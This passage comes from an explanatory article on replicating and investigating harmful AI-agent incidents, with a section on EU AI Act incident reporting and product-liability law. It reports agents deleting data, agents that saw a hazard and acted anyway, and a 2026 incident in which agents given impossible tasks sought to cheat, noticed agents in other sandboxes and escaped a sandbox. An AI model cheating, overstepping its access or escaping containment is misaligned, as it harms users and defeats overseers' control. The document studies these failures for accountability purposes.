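where "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in place or removes it. (Wang and colleagues use "hazard" for the part of the surroundings that the report blames, which is narrower than Thomas's definition.)

Suppose the agent deletes the data in 7 of 15 runs with the shared database and in none of 15 without it. If the database made no difference, all seven deletions would occur in the runs with the database by chance in about one of 300 such experiments. With only three deletions, the chance would be about 11%, too high to support the report. If an agent does no harm in 15 runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 20%.

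From 253 reports, the system built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Agents based on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Wang and colleagues say that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but the five models did so in only 57 of the 108 in the main experiment. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more worked after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a detail of the product.

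They also looked for the cause in individual runs. For each of 208 harmful runs, they went back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several single edits. If an edit removed the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not, they counted what the edit changed as a cause, and a run could have more than one.

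| Cause or outcome | Harmful runs, out of 208 |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step or put pressure on the agent | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 |
| The agent needed the user to repeat a rule | 32 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |
| Rare slip that seldom recurred | 14 |

At least one edit removed the harm in 118 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the test counts an edit only if the 95% intervals for the rates of harmful choices with and without it don't overlap. With five tries for each, that requires a drop from five harmful choices to none. In 62 runs, several edits each removed the harm, so a report that names one cause may be correct and still leave out others.

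Warnings worked best when they stated the consequence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note after each tool output that gave the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 runs, while a note that gave only the hazard left it at 58%. Similarly, Mythos 5 changed course in response to an outright statement but not to signs it had to interpret.

ROGUE-AI also replicated part of the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR had read the agents' messages from the incident and found that agents given an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat and had noticed agents in other sandboxes. In the replication, 11 of 35 agents that couldn't finish their task asked for help on a message board listed in their configuration. When the configuration listed a read-only page instead, none of 70 agents posted. The replication did not include the escape from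 the sandbox because an offline test could not reproduce it.

A successful replication shows that the blamed hazard can produce the harm. It can't show that the hazard caused the original incident, because few reports name the model or include the conversation that led up to the harmful step. The rebuilding is also uncertain. When a second system rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two rebuilds gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only six. An investigator would want both the original runs and matched copies with the hazard removed. Anthropic had the original runs but no matched copy without the open connection, while ROGUE-AI has matched copies but not the original runs.

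### What the law asks for

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report and investigate serious incidents. A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

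A "reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than Halpern's definition of an actual cause, and the provider can meet it without locating anything inside the network. A more demanding rule forbids the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. If the model's developer regularly replaces its weights, complying presumably means keeping the old ones. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but not to record activations, or the random choices needed for an exact replay.

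The Act originally set most of these rules to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 if the systems are stand-alone and 2 August 2028 if they are built into regulated products. The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, so Article 73 would not apply directly to the missed pedestrian.

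Since August 2025, a separate rule has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, providers should also give a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Anthropic's September study contains most of this information, even though it found no root cause in training. But a serious incident has to involve harm such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property, so a break-in that does little damage may not count.

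The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. A pedestrian hit by a car driven by an end-to-end model might have to explain a latent representation to prove the defect and that it caused the injury.

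Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

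A further presumption covers technically complex products. It applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, and shows that what remains unproved is at least likely. The examples of complexity in the directive's recitals include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant doesn't have to explain how those internal workings make the proof difficult.

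The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that no car could have stopped in time. A recording and a good simulator might be enough to show that. Probes and NLAs would be less useful, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, whichever part is responsible. Showing that the encoder represented the pedestrian correctly would not help the manufacturer if the planner then failed to stop the car.

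The injured pedestrian does not have to show whether the fault lay in the training data, the weights, the numerical precision or somewhere else. The manufacturer may have to show this if it wants to recover its payment from a supplier. A carmaker that bought its vision encoder from another company would need to prove that the encoder was defective, which would require the kind of test that Hu and colleagues tried on an image classifier with ten classes.
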